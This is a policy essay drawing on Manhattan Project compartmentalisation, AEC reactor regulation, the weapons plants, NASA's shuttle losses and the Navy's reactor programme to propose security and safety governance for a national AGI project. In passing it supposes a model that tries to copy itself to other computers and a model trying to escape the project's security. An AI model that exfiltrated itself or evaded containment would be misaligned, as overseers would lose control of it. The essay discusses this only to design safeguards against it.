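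Laboratories exchanged information under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves met Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, to settle what their staffs could tell each other. They agreed to exchange only data that would help the work at both places. The agreement named the people who could take part and excluded production reactors, weapons and timetables. Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer looked for a compromise between the free exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's stricter system, according to Wellerstein's commentary on a memo from the same month in *Documents from Restricted Data*.

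Groves later called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". He also thought it made people more efficient because it made them "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. Many of the scientists thought it slowed them down. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the project could have had the bomb 18 months earlier if separate groups had been able to put together what they knew about uranium-235, though his figure is a guess that can't be tested. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, partly because compartmentalisation depressed him. James Franck, another physicist, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be unrelenting, but said the policy had wasted talent and time.

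In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls taking over a group of young Army engineers at Los Alamos who used punched-card machines to calculate how the bomb would explode. They had finished three problems in nine months, and nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them. The engineers began working at night and inventing better methods, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. Feynman credits the explanation alone. But the previous head had stopped supervising the group, and under Feynman it also ran two or three problems through the machines at once, so some of the ninefold gain probably had other causes.

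British officials who arrived in late 1942 found that the Americans also used compartmentalisation as an excuse to withhold information from them. A country hosting an international AI project could do the same to its partners without breaking any voting rule.

### Keeping Congress out

Groves wrote that the policy bound Congress as well as soldiers and executive branch officials, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. Rank alone did not give anyone access. One reason for including Congress was the risk of leaks. Vannevar Bush warned Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Wellerstein finds that the project's leaders also feared interference. Congress could have stopped the project by cutting its funds or forcing a public debate, whereas German knowledge of it probably could not have.

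The leaders told Congress more only when they needed much more money. They expected to spend at least $600 million in fiscal year 1945, too much to hide in the Army's general engineering budget. In February 1944, with Roosevelt's approval, Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives. Stimson and Bush briefed four senators in June. The legislators promised to get the money approved without revealing what it was for, and most of their colleagues voted for it on trust.

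Albert Engel of Michigan, a member of the House Appropriations Committee, was among those who objected. In February 1945 he wrote to Stimson that he had heard a barrel of the project's product would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year. He threatened to oppose the funds and air his concerns publicly. Stimson and another committee member talked him out of it by promising him a visit to some of the outlying sites. In May, Engel and four other congressmen spent two days at Oak Ridge and returned convinced that the money had been well spent. Their main guide was Groves, whose spending they were supposed to be checking, and the plants were already running by then.

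### A hazard at Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the far more common uranium-238. If enough uranium-235 collects in one place, a chain reaction can start by accident. The reaction would be much weaker than a bomb, but its radiation could kill everyone nearby. The amount needed is called the critical mass, and it depends on what surrounds the uranium. Water lowers the critical mass sharply because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones.

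The Army kept its knowledge of the bomb at Los Alamos. As Feynman tells it, senior staff at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the people below them did not even know what they were making. The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, which Feynman remembered as about 20 kilograms. It concluded that there was no danger because the plant would never hold that much at one time. Nobody responsible for the plant had considered that uranium has a much lower critical mass in water. Feynman put it at perhaps a hundredth of the dry amount. That is somewhat too low, but less than a kilogram can go critical in the worst conditions.

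The physics was already public. Enrico Fermi had discovered in 1934 that slow neutrons were unusually effective at causing nuclear reactions, and by 1940 physicists had published that slow neutrons split uranium-235. An engineer at Oak Ridge could have read this in a library, but he would not have seen why it mattered unless he knew what he was handling.

The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the danger while looking into a different problem. Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 in its samples despite written instructions from Los Alamos, and Segrè insisted on going to see for himself. The Army at first refused, citing its policy of keeping Los Alamos information in one place. Once inside, he saw workers wheeling along a large container of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. When they said yes, he asked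 whether it would explode. Oak Ridge had so far produced only tiny amounts of uranium-235, so the danger lay mainly in the plans for larger quantities. According to Feynman, the Army at first thought the visit had been a mistake because it had upset people.

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where material would collect. At Los Alamos one group calculated safe limits for uranium in water, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Feynman then flew to Oak Ridge and found the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but missed others on the far side of the same wall, close enough to add to the danger. The plant could fix the problem fairly simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keeping the boxes further apart.

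An Army colonel wanted Feynman to give the engineers the rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them and, on Oppenheimer's instructions, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel agreed after five minutes. After Feynman's lecture, the engineers set up groups to make their own calculations and redesigned the plant so that uranium would not build up if any single valve stuck. When Feynman returned some months later to review the drawings, he pointed at a symbol he did not recognise and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that they had overlooked it. They could correct the mistake themselves because they now knew what they were trying to prevent.

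Feynman told this story decades later, partly for laughs, and may well have improved the dialogue, but the work was real. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, summarising research by the historian Peter Galison, lists Feynman's work as a safety supervisor at Oak Ridge, done at Oppenheimer's request, among his main wartime projects. Oak Ridge continued to study the hazard. According to Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, Dixon Callihan set up a group there in late 1945 to find safe limits for uranium compounds in the gaseous diffusion plant. He later designed a laboratory where staff could run such experiments by remote control from behind shielding.

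Groves's rule entitled each person to everything he needed for his job, which should have prevented the danger. It failed because the officers who decided what each person needed did not understand the physics well enough, and the engineers did not know there was anything to ask. An AI project could repeat the mistake. If security rules stopped safety testers from telling data centre staff that a model had tried to copy itself to other computers, those staff might treat strange network traffic as an ordinary fault.

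### Spies and other leaks

The Manhattan Project's security service investigated more than 1,500 leaks, according to a declassified volume of the project's history (Aftergood 2014). Most of the leaks that investigators traced came from carelessness or ignorance. They also found about 100 cases of espionage, none of them by Germany or Japan. The lack of known German or Japanese espionage may not show that the security system was effective, since Wellerstein attributes it largely to the weakness of Axis intelligence in the United States, which missed several prominent leaks.

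The Soviet Union, an American ally at the time, did much better. In October 1942 a Communist Party official on the West Coast told a party member at the Berkeley laboratory to keep his job so he could learn about the secret work. Information from Berkeley soon reached the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts. By early 1944 a Soviet agent had sources at the Chicago laboratory too. The Army worked hard to catch such people. One of its agents worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

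The Army did not discover the most damaging espionage, which took place at Los Alamos, until after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, he passed on bomb secrets from June 1945, but he had been working for Soviet intelligence since 1941, when he was still in Britain. Compartmentalisation could not keep the plutonium bomb's design from him because his job was to work on it. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, also passed material to Soviet agents. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

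Compartmentalisation probably limited the losses elsewhere. The sources at Berkeley and Chicago could pass on only what they had access to, and neither laboratory had the full design of the bomb. The policy was more effective on people at the edges of the project than on those at its centre.

Urgency also weakened security. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer concluded that Oppenheimer might still have links to the Communist Party. The officer mentioned replacing him as an option, but recommended that Groves and the head of Army intelligence warn him in person, and that he get bodyguards who would also watch him. Groves ordered his clearance the next month because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves considered him loyal, and no good evidence has since shown that he spied. But the decision followed a general policy of weighing the risk an employee posed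 against his usefulness, with speed as the first priority. A national AI project would have to make similar judgements about researchers with ties to China.

Secrecy can itself reveal a project. In early 1945 a group of visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. When American security officers looked for the leak, the visitors said they had worked out for themselves what was going on. Later that year Irving Langmuir, a chemist at General Electric, told Congress that the military had refused to let American and British atomic scientists attend a meeting in Moscow in June. Time reported that he thought this should have tipped off the Russians. A large AI project would be even harder to hide, since its data centres would be visible from space and well-known researchers would suddenly stop publishing.

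### "Born secret"

Much of the wartime system became permanent, though it was meant for an emergency. In November 1945 a committee of leading scientists under Richard Tolman, an adviser to Groves, drew up a system for releasing wartime research. Wellerstein credits it with recognising degrees of danger, where the wartime rules had treated information as either dangerous or not. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made secrecy the default. Its category of "restricted data" covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power, unless the AEC decided publication would be safe.

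Restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. People later called it "born secret". In principle, the rule covered even a private physicist's own calculations. A similar law for AI could stop a university researcher from publishing a training method she had discovered independently, or an outside evaluator from describing how a model had failed. Congress gave industry more access in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power stations, but the restricted data category still exists.

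The Act also changed how officials judged people. At the AEC's 1954 review of Oppenheimer's clearance, Groves testified that he would not clear him under the law as he read it. He thought the Act did not let officials give any weight to a person's usefulness or past service, which he had considered when he cleared Oppenheimer in 1943.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, took the opposite approach. Under the convention that twelve European states signed in 1953, it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Scientists from rival countries could work there during the Cold War partly because it had no secrets to steal. This rule suits particle physics because the results are knowledge about nature, with little immediate military or commercial value. The main result of a frontier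 AI project would be a model, and applying CERN's rule literally might require the project to release the weights. The rule would fit a joint body for safety research better, although some of that research would also be dangerous to publish.

### Protecting model weights

Stolen weights would be more useful to a thief than Fuchs's notes were to the Soviet Union, which still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only suitable computers to run it. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) points out that the files can be terabytes in size but are trivial to copy for anyone with unrestricted access. It draws on a study from RAND, a policy research organisation, that defines five levels of security for AI models. These range from a level meant to stop amateurs to one meant to stop the best state espionage groups,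 which may employ more than 1,000 people and spend years on one operation.

Such a group might hack a lab's network while also recruiting its staff and tampering with its hardware before delivery. It might also measure a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model inside. Defending against this could require guards, checks on where every component came from, and data centres with no outside connection. Companies can pay for much of this, but they cannot investigate foreign agents as the FBI can, and they depend on the government for classified warnings and security clearances.

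The government's methods would be hard to apply to a whole lab. A security clearance can take months or years, and by some measures nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, thinks only small groups working directly on the most advanced models would need the strictest rules, because most staff don't need to read the full weights. This form of compartmentalisation is much less harmful than the one at Oak Ridge, because a lab can keep an engineer from copying the weights and still tell her everything it knows about what the model might do.

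Using a model creates further risks, because a rival can train a smaller model to imitate its answers. Researchers have also extracted part of an OpenAI model by sending it questions through its public interface. In 2025 Nevo knew of no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet without exposing it to such attacks. A project would therefore have to accept some leakage if it sold access to its models, or give up the revenue and most of the public benefit by isolating itself fully.

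### Is one project easier to secure?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful treatment of whether a merger would improve security, though it is described as a rough research note. Forethought expects a merged project to be more secure, other things being equal, because there would be fewer security systems to defend and perhaps fewer models. The project would also have more money than any one lab and better access to government protection.

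To illustrate the first advantage with invented numbers, suppose that four labs each have a 10 per cent chance of having their best model stolen in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one lab loses its model is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34 per cent. A single project would do better as long as its risk stayed below that. But the thefts might not be independent. If all four labs relied on the same flawed component, one attack could work against all of them, and the combined risk would be closer to 10 per cent. The merger would then reduce the risk much less, or not at all.

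The single project would also be a more valuable target. If it pooled the labs' computing power, its model might be more advanced than any the separate labs would have built, so one theft would do more damage. Forethought expects rivals to attack such a project harder, and possibly earlier, before its defences were ready. A national project would probably begin with a vote in Congress or a presidential announcement, so foreign intelligence services would know when to start their attacks. The merged project could also grow larger than the separate labs combined, which would give attackers more employees to bribe and more buildings to break into.

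Whether merging American AI projects improves security may depend on who is trying to steal the models. Better defences would keep out criminals and weaker states, so Forethought thinks a merger would be more likely to limit the spread of dangerous models than to stop China from stealing them. China has some of the best spies, and a single American project would give it a stronger reason to use them.

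The government could get much of the security benefit without a merger by imposing high security standards on several labs and helping the labs meet them. Companies would have a strong commercial reason to comply if they could not otherwise stay in the market. But the government might not give several private companies its best defences. Intelligence agencies may be reluctant to share classified methods with firms they do not control, and vetting staff at four labs would probably take longer than at one. If the agencies would fully protect only a state project, the security case for merging is considerably stronger.

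### What an AI project would need to hide

Model weights deserve the strictest protection, whoever owns them. The case for keeping other information secret depends on what an outsider could do with it.

| Information | Possible harm from release | What the project could still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief can run the model and strip out its safeguards | What the model can do and how many people can reach the weights |
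| Some training methods | Rivals can build a similar model more cheaply | A full account to reviewers with security clearance |
| Security arrangements | Attackers learn where the gaps are | Whether outside testers managed to break in |
| Incidents | Usually embarrassment, but sometimes a flaw that others can exploit | The cause, the harm and the remedy, with technical details after a repair |
| Risk assessments | Mostly embarrassment, apart from instructions for dangerous uses | The evidence and reasoning, without those instructions |

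The categories overlap in practice. A detailed report of how a model helped a tester design a biological weapon could help someone else do it. At Oak Ridge, the colonel hesitated because the physics that the engineers needed for their safety was also part of the knowledge behind the bomb. A project could handle most such cases by publishing a general account and giving the details to people with clearance. The staff who operate a dangerous system should get the details first.

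Selective disclosure can also help protect secrets. In early 1944 Manhattan Project officials began preparing press releases and a technical history to publish once the bomb was revealed. *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the US Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI), says they believed that releasing some facts would make the rest easier to guard. The history, the Smyth Report, came out within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, but the government alone chose what went into it. An AI project with the same freedom could publish its successes and classify its accidents, so somebody outside the project would need the power to challenge those choices.

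## Who has authority over safety

Safety authority is the power to refuse permission to proceed on safety grounds. Large technical projects have people who look for dangers, but they often lack that power or depend on the managers they are supposed to check. The AEC, the nuclear weapons plants and NASA each had to deliver a technology and judge whether it was safe, and all three played down or concealed serious dangers. The US Navy combined the same two roles in its reactor programme and had a much better record, so combining them cannot fully explain the failures.

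### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the new industry and regulating it. The commissioners had a regulatory staff, which reviewed applications to build and run power plants, and a reactor development division, which worked on new designs and also ran the safety experiments. The regulators were not careless. When outside experts recommended lower radiation limits in the late 1950s, the AEC adopted them promptly, according to the NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962*. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the agency that later took over this work.)

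As orders for reactors rose between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory caseload grew by about 600 per cent, but its regulatory staff grew by only about 50 per cent. Utilities were also ordering units of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when the industry's operating experience was with units of 200 megawatts or less. The utilities and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, complained that licensing took too long.

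A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in its core continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. Engineers had long assumed that the containment building around the reactor would hold in the radioactivity if the fuel did melt. In October 1967, a task force that the AEC had set up at the urging of its outside reactor safety advisers reported that a meltdown might breach the building. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had fully tested under accident conditions.

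The reactor development division controlled the experiments that could have settled the matter. Its head, Milton Shaw, also ran the development of the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, which the commissioners considered a national priority. When budgets tightened, Shaw cut safety research on existing reactors and increased it for breeders. Annual spending on safety research for existing reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, according to a longer NRC history. The regulatory staff needed the results but had no control over the money. There were other causes of delay, including a contractor that managed the main test reactor badly. White House budget officials also asked why the AEC needed more research on the safety of reactors it was already licensing.

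In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked its path, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. Nobody had predicted this, which cast doubt on the methods engineers used to calculate what would happen in an accident. It did not prove that the real systems would fail, because the model had one cooling loop and real plants had two to four. Tests at Oak Ridge then showed that the metal tubes around the fuel could become brittle well below the temperature that manufacturers considered safe.

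Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, told a task force to report within a month and wanted no public discussion of the results before then. The AEC did not tell even the Joint Committee about the problem until two of its members heard of it on a visit to Idaho. Meanwhile Stephen Hanauer, who led the task force, learned that the researchers had taken the test model apart to build a better one. There was no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve people working on these supporting tests were about to lose their jobs, and Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

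The Washington Post published the story on 26 May 1971. On 19 June, before Hanauer's group had finished its report, the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling. They limited the temperature of the fuel tubes to 2,300°F (1,260°C) and required manufacturers to assume that some of the emergency water would be lost. The AEC expected the rules to reduce the power of two Florida reactors by 7 or 8 per cent, but their timing had more to do with politics than with the evidence. The Joint Committee was about to open hearings on licensing, dozens of applications were waiting, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder.

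After further criticism, the AEC held public hearings on the rules. The hearings took 135 days, produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript and showed that the agency's own experts disagreed with each other. The final rule of December 1973 made small but important changes.

By then critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Congress split the agency in 1974, although safety was not the only reason. After the Arab oil embargo, Nixon had asked for a new agency that would concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. The Energy Reorganization Act gave development to an Energy Research and Development Administration and civilian regulation to the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

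The NRC carried on the regulatory staff's work, but officials with reactors to develop could no longer easily overrule it. But the split did not give the regulators better knowledge. Both the AEC and the NRC had assumed that a serious loss of coolant would most likely start with a break in a large pipe. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania started with a valve that stuck open. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced it to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. The containment held and very little radioactivity escaped. An independent regulator can evidently have the same blind spots as the industry it regulates.

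### The weapons plants

The 1974 law left the nuclear weapons plants without an independent safety regulator. The Energy Research and Development Administration took them over from the AEC and passed them to the Energy Department in 1977. Each agency judged the safety of plants whose output it had to deliver, and secrecy made it hard for anyone else to check. In December 1949 Hanford secretly released radioactive iodine into the air as an experiment. People living downwind did not learn about it until the Energy Department released documents in 1986. In 1989 the FBI searched Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs, for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the plant at the time, pleaded guilty in 1992.

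AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* describes 40 years of environmental and health problems at sites from Washington State to South Carolina. In the 1980s, the press reported contaminated air, soil and water and unsafe work with radioactive materials, and Congress investigated. The Spokesman-Review's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026) calls Hanford the most contaminated site in the Western Hemisphere.

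In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to oversee the plants. The president appoints up to five experts in nuclear safety, with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department must give the board access to its sites and respond to its recommendations, but, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, it does not have to accept them. The board therefore has no safety authority in the strict sense, and its influence depends on the department wanting to avoid the embarrassment of refusing good advice.

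Even this influence has weakened. The board has lacked the three members it needs for a quorum since January 2025. A 2020 defence law prevents most members from staying on after their terms end, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), so an administration can shrink the board by not replacing them. The acting chairman's term ran out in October 2025, leaving a single member (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025). The DNFSB (2025) said it would continue to operate without the quorum it needed for certain formal actions. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board would essentially be able to give only nonbinding advice. Its recommendations were never binding either, but the department had to answer them.

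The board's access to information has also become a problem. In January 2026 the DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the energy secretary had not formally denied any of its requests in the previous six months, though it complained of delays. By the summer its chair was reporting outright denials to Congress. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the board could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases. In September a bipartisan committee of New Mexico's legislature called the obstruction of the board and a rollback of the department's own safety rules an "urgent threat" to workers and communities (nuclear-news, *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls*, 2026).

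The plants kept running throughout. When the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) lacks members or documents, the Energy Department loses an adviser but keeps all its authority to act.

### NASA before Challenger and Columbia

NASA had much less to hide than the weapons plants, and it employed many safety staff. The space shuttle Challenger still broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. The seals had malfunctioned on earlier flights, but neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had tested them adequately or fixed them. Managers at both organizations came to regard the fault as an acceptable risk, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which reviews the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

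The night before the Challenger accident, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against launching in such cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised NASA for making the company prove that a launch would be dangerous. The engineers couldn't prove that because they had too little data on how the seals behaved in the cold. If NASA had asked for proof that the launch was safe, the same lack of data would have been a reason to wait.

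The commission also blamed pressure to fly more often. The shuttle was the country's main way of reaching orbit, so any delay held up satellites and other missions that had no alternative. A national AI project that had replaced all the labs could face similar pressure from a government that had no other source of models.

NASA responded to the accident by opening a safety office at its headquarters. The commission had wanted this office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA did not give it that authority. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked. Congress's auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and it was still in place when NASA lost a second shuttle.

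A piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth sixteen days later, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck shuttles repeatedly over 22 years, and managers had come to see the damage as maintenance to be done after landing. This time engineers wanted pictures of the shuttle in orbit to assess the damage. Managers decided the pictures were unnecessary and spent at least as much time on whether people had followed proper procedures as on why they wanted the pictures. The managers also had a fixed date for delivering a new part to the International Space Station.

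The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety organisation could do little to check the shuttle programme because it depended on the programme for its resources. Programme managers in effect bought safety services from the space centres, so they decided how much checking was done. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and was expected to assess his own activities. After NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor in 1996, it cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half and lost many of the engineers who could have challenged the contractor's work.

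The investigators found that, in practice, not every NASA employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, although NASA officials had told them that anyone could. They also found that dissenting opinions had trouble moving up the hierarchy, even though the agency had an anonymous reporting system. Their chairman, Harold Gehman, called the organisational problems "just as important as the foam" (Government Executive, *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion*, 2003).

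Some of this is hindsight. Managers were tracking thousands of hazards, so the foam was a less obvious warning then than it looks now, and the investigators acknowledged that NASA dealt aggressively with most threats. The finding about money is more convincing because auditors had made it 13 years before the accident.

### The Navy's record

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department, is responsible for the nuclear reactors in American warships from their design to their disposal. Much of its work is secret. By 2003 the Navy had operated reactors for a combined 5,500 years or more without a reactor accident, while NASA's space shuttles had spent about three years in orbit.

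The Navy lost two nuclear submarines, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968. It began SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding and help submarines recover from it, two months after losing the Thresher. Existing submarines had to keep to limits on depth and manoeuvres until SUBSAFE certified them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was most impressed that, in both programmes, the people responsible for costs and schedules did not control the safety requirements. A separate technical authority wrote the requirements and decided whether to allow exceptions. Under SUBSAFE, a programme manager who wanted to relax a rule needed approval from both this authority and the organisation that checked compliance. NASA had clear rules too, but its managers could waive them more easily. SUBSAFE was also relatively immune to budget pressure.

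The investigators praised several practices at Naval Reactors too. Leaders asked for minority opinions, and if nobody offered one, management had to examine the proposal critically itself. Contractors made their technical recommendations in formal written reports after peer review. The director served for at least eight years, long enough to still be in charge when the results of a bad decision appeared. Staff recorded the reasons for every technical requirement, so their successors would know what they were giving up if they changed it. Since 1996 the office had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, while NASA did not use the accident to train its own new engineers.

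Naval Reactors both develops reactors and rules on their safety, as the AEC did, so it does not fit the usual lesson from the AEC that one agency should not do both. The difference seems to be who had the final say. At the AEC, the people developing the breeder reactor could take money from safety research, and the commissioners supported them. At Naval Reactors, the engineers who owned the technical requirements were responsible for safety, and commanders had to operate within the limits those engineers set. The Navy's record also suggests that secrecy need not ruin safety. It may do less damage where the people who know the secrets have the power to act on them.

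This evidence is limited because the investigators picked the Navy programmes for their success, compared them mainly with one agency that had failed, and did not look for organisations that had the same features but still failed. The Navy also runs many similar reactors for decades, which gives it time to learn from small faults. A frontier AI project would train new kinds of models every few months, and its engineers might not know what requirements to write.

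The third model in the Columbia report was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies US Air Force rockets before launch. Rockets that went through this process failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The rockets and their payloads may have differed in other ways, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the checking. The Aerospace Corporation is still a precedent for involving an outside evaluator in an AI project from the design stage.

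### Seven safety features for an AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with experts to propose seven safety features for an AGI project under direct US government control. She takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea.

| Feature | What the project would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report dangerous abilities to leaders quickly and protect staff who disagree |
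| Pause protocols | Define risks that require work to stop, and let both staff and leaders stop it |
| Board oversight | Give a board of technical experts legal power to approve or refuse major steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check the project's safety practices and another estimate the risk of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Track rival countries' progress and plan for crises such as the theft of a model |
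| Verification project | Develop ways to check whether countries are obeying an agreement to limit AI |
| Automated research plan | Limit how much authority AI systems have over research and how far they may speed it up |

The geopolitics division is partly a safety measure. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that exaggerated fears of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the people who assess rivals from those who build AGI, so that the builders could not exaggerate a foreign threat to justify going faster.

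#### Reporting channels

Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, the system American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

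The Idaho results reached the AEC's director of regulation within a few months, but the AEC then kept them from Congress, so faster internal reporting would not have helped much. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, warnings would go to the project's board, chosen officials in the executive branch, and the audit and risk teams. Congress might get twice-yearly reports from an inspector general, which would be too slow for results like Idaho's. A duty to tell a congressional committee within days would close this gap, and the committee could receive the information in secret.

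She also proposes a dissent channel modelled on the NRC's. A panel of three experts, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would have to resolve a technical disagreement instead of just recording it. The employee could stay anonymous behind a representative and appeal against the result. This is an improvement on NASA's reporting system, which let people complain but didn't entitle them to a decision. But the panel would need to be fast, given that Columbia's engineers had about two weeks.

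A list of dangerous abilities can cover only what its writers think of. Nobody had expected steam to block the emergency water, and regulators had paid too little attention to small failures like the stuck valve at Three Mile Island. Staff also have to know enough to recognise a danger, as the uranium hazard at Oak Ridge showed. The Navy's habit of asking for objections might catch more unexpected problems than a channel that people have to use on their own initiative.

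#### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse would choose the members of the project's board on the model of the DNFSB but give them much more power. An act of Congress would let the board approve or refuse the training of larger models and the use of new ones inside the project. At several checkpoints, technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. This would reverse the burden of proof that NASA put on Morton Thiokol's engineers.

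It would also change what happens when seats are empty. The weapons plants can carry on without a working DNFSB, but the AGI project could not proceed without its board's approval. A president who wanted the project to continue would have a reason to fill the seats, though perhaps with people he expected to agree with him. The law would also have to say how to count votes. If a five-seat board needs a two-thirds majority, approval takes four votes when the law counts every seat, but only two when it counts sitting members and two seats are empty.

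Binding authority does little for safety if the people who hold it badly want the project to go ahead. The AEC's commissioners could delay licences until they had better evidence on emergency cooling, but they also wanted reactors built. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes limiting the board to technical safety as far as possible and leaving strategy to others. The AEC's history supports her proposal, although she admits that fear of falling behind a rival could still affect how much risk board members accept.

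The board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. It would also need its own experts to interpret what it found. NASA's safety officials often sat in meetings where the other side had more information and more people to analyse it. The NRC's five commissioners have a staff of nearly 3,000. An AGI board would have far fewer decisions to make, but it could not judge a long safety case if its only help came from the people who wrote it.

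#### A separate risk team

The risk team's only job would be to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended a clear distinction between assessing risks and deciding what to do about them. It did not recommend separate staffs for the two tasks, because they might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separation in this case and proposes weekly meetings to keep the teams in touch.

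Putting a safety team in a separate box on the organisation chart may do little to make it independent. NASA's safety offices were separate, but the shuttle programme paid for them. Hastings-Woodhouse puts the risk team inside the project but does not say who would set its budget. If the project's managers did, they could use the budget to weaken the team without telling it what to conclude. Congress or the board should probably fund the team instead, with enough money to cover the computing power for its own experiments. The AEC's regulators could not order the expensive tests they needed to answer some of their questions.

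The historical case for putting a number on the risk is weaker. In 1972 the AEC commissioned a study of the likelihood of a severe reactor accident. The final version, published in 1975, concluded that the risks were very small compared with those of fires, dam failures and plane crashes. Critics objected that it left out many of the ways an accident could happen, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. In September 2001, less than a year and a half before the loss of Columbia, a senior NASA official told Congress that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

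The figures reassured people more than the evidence justified, although neither accident proves them wrong, since unlikely things happen. Estimates for AI would be even weaker, and Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody has an established method for making them. In the Navy's submarine programme, engineers instead assumed that a particular failure had happened and checked whether the design could survive it. An AI project could ask similar questions, such as whether its security would hold if a model were trying to escape. The answers would be easier to check than probability estimates, though they would not give the board an overall probability.

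## How rival firms share what they know

Competing labs each learn things about dangerous models that would help the others. A merger would in principle pool that knowledge. The American chipmakers that founded SEMATECH wanted to pool some of their knowledge while remaining competitors, and economists have tried to measure what they gained.

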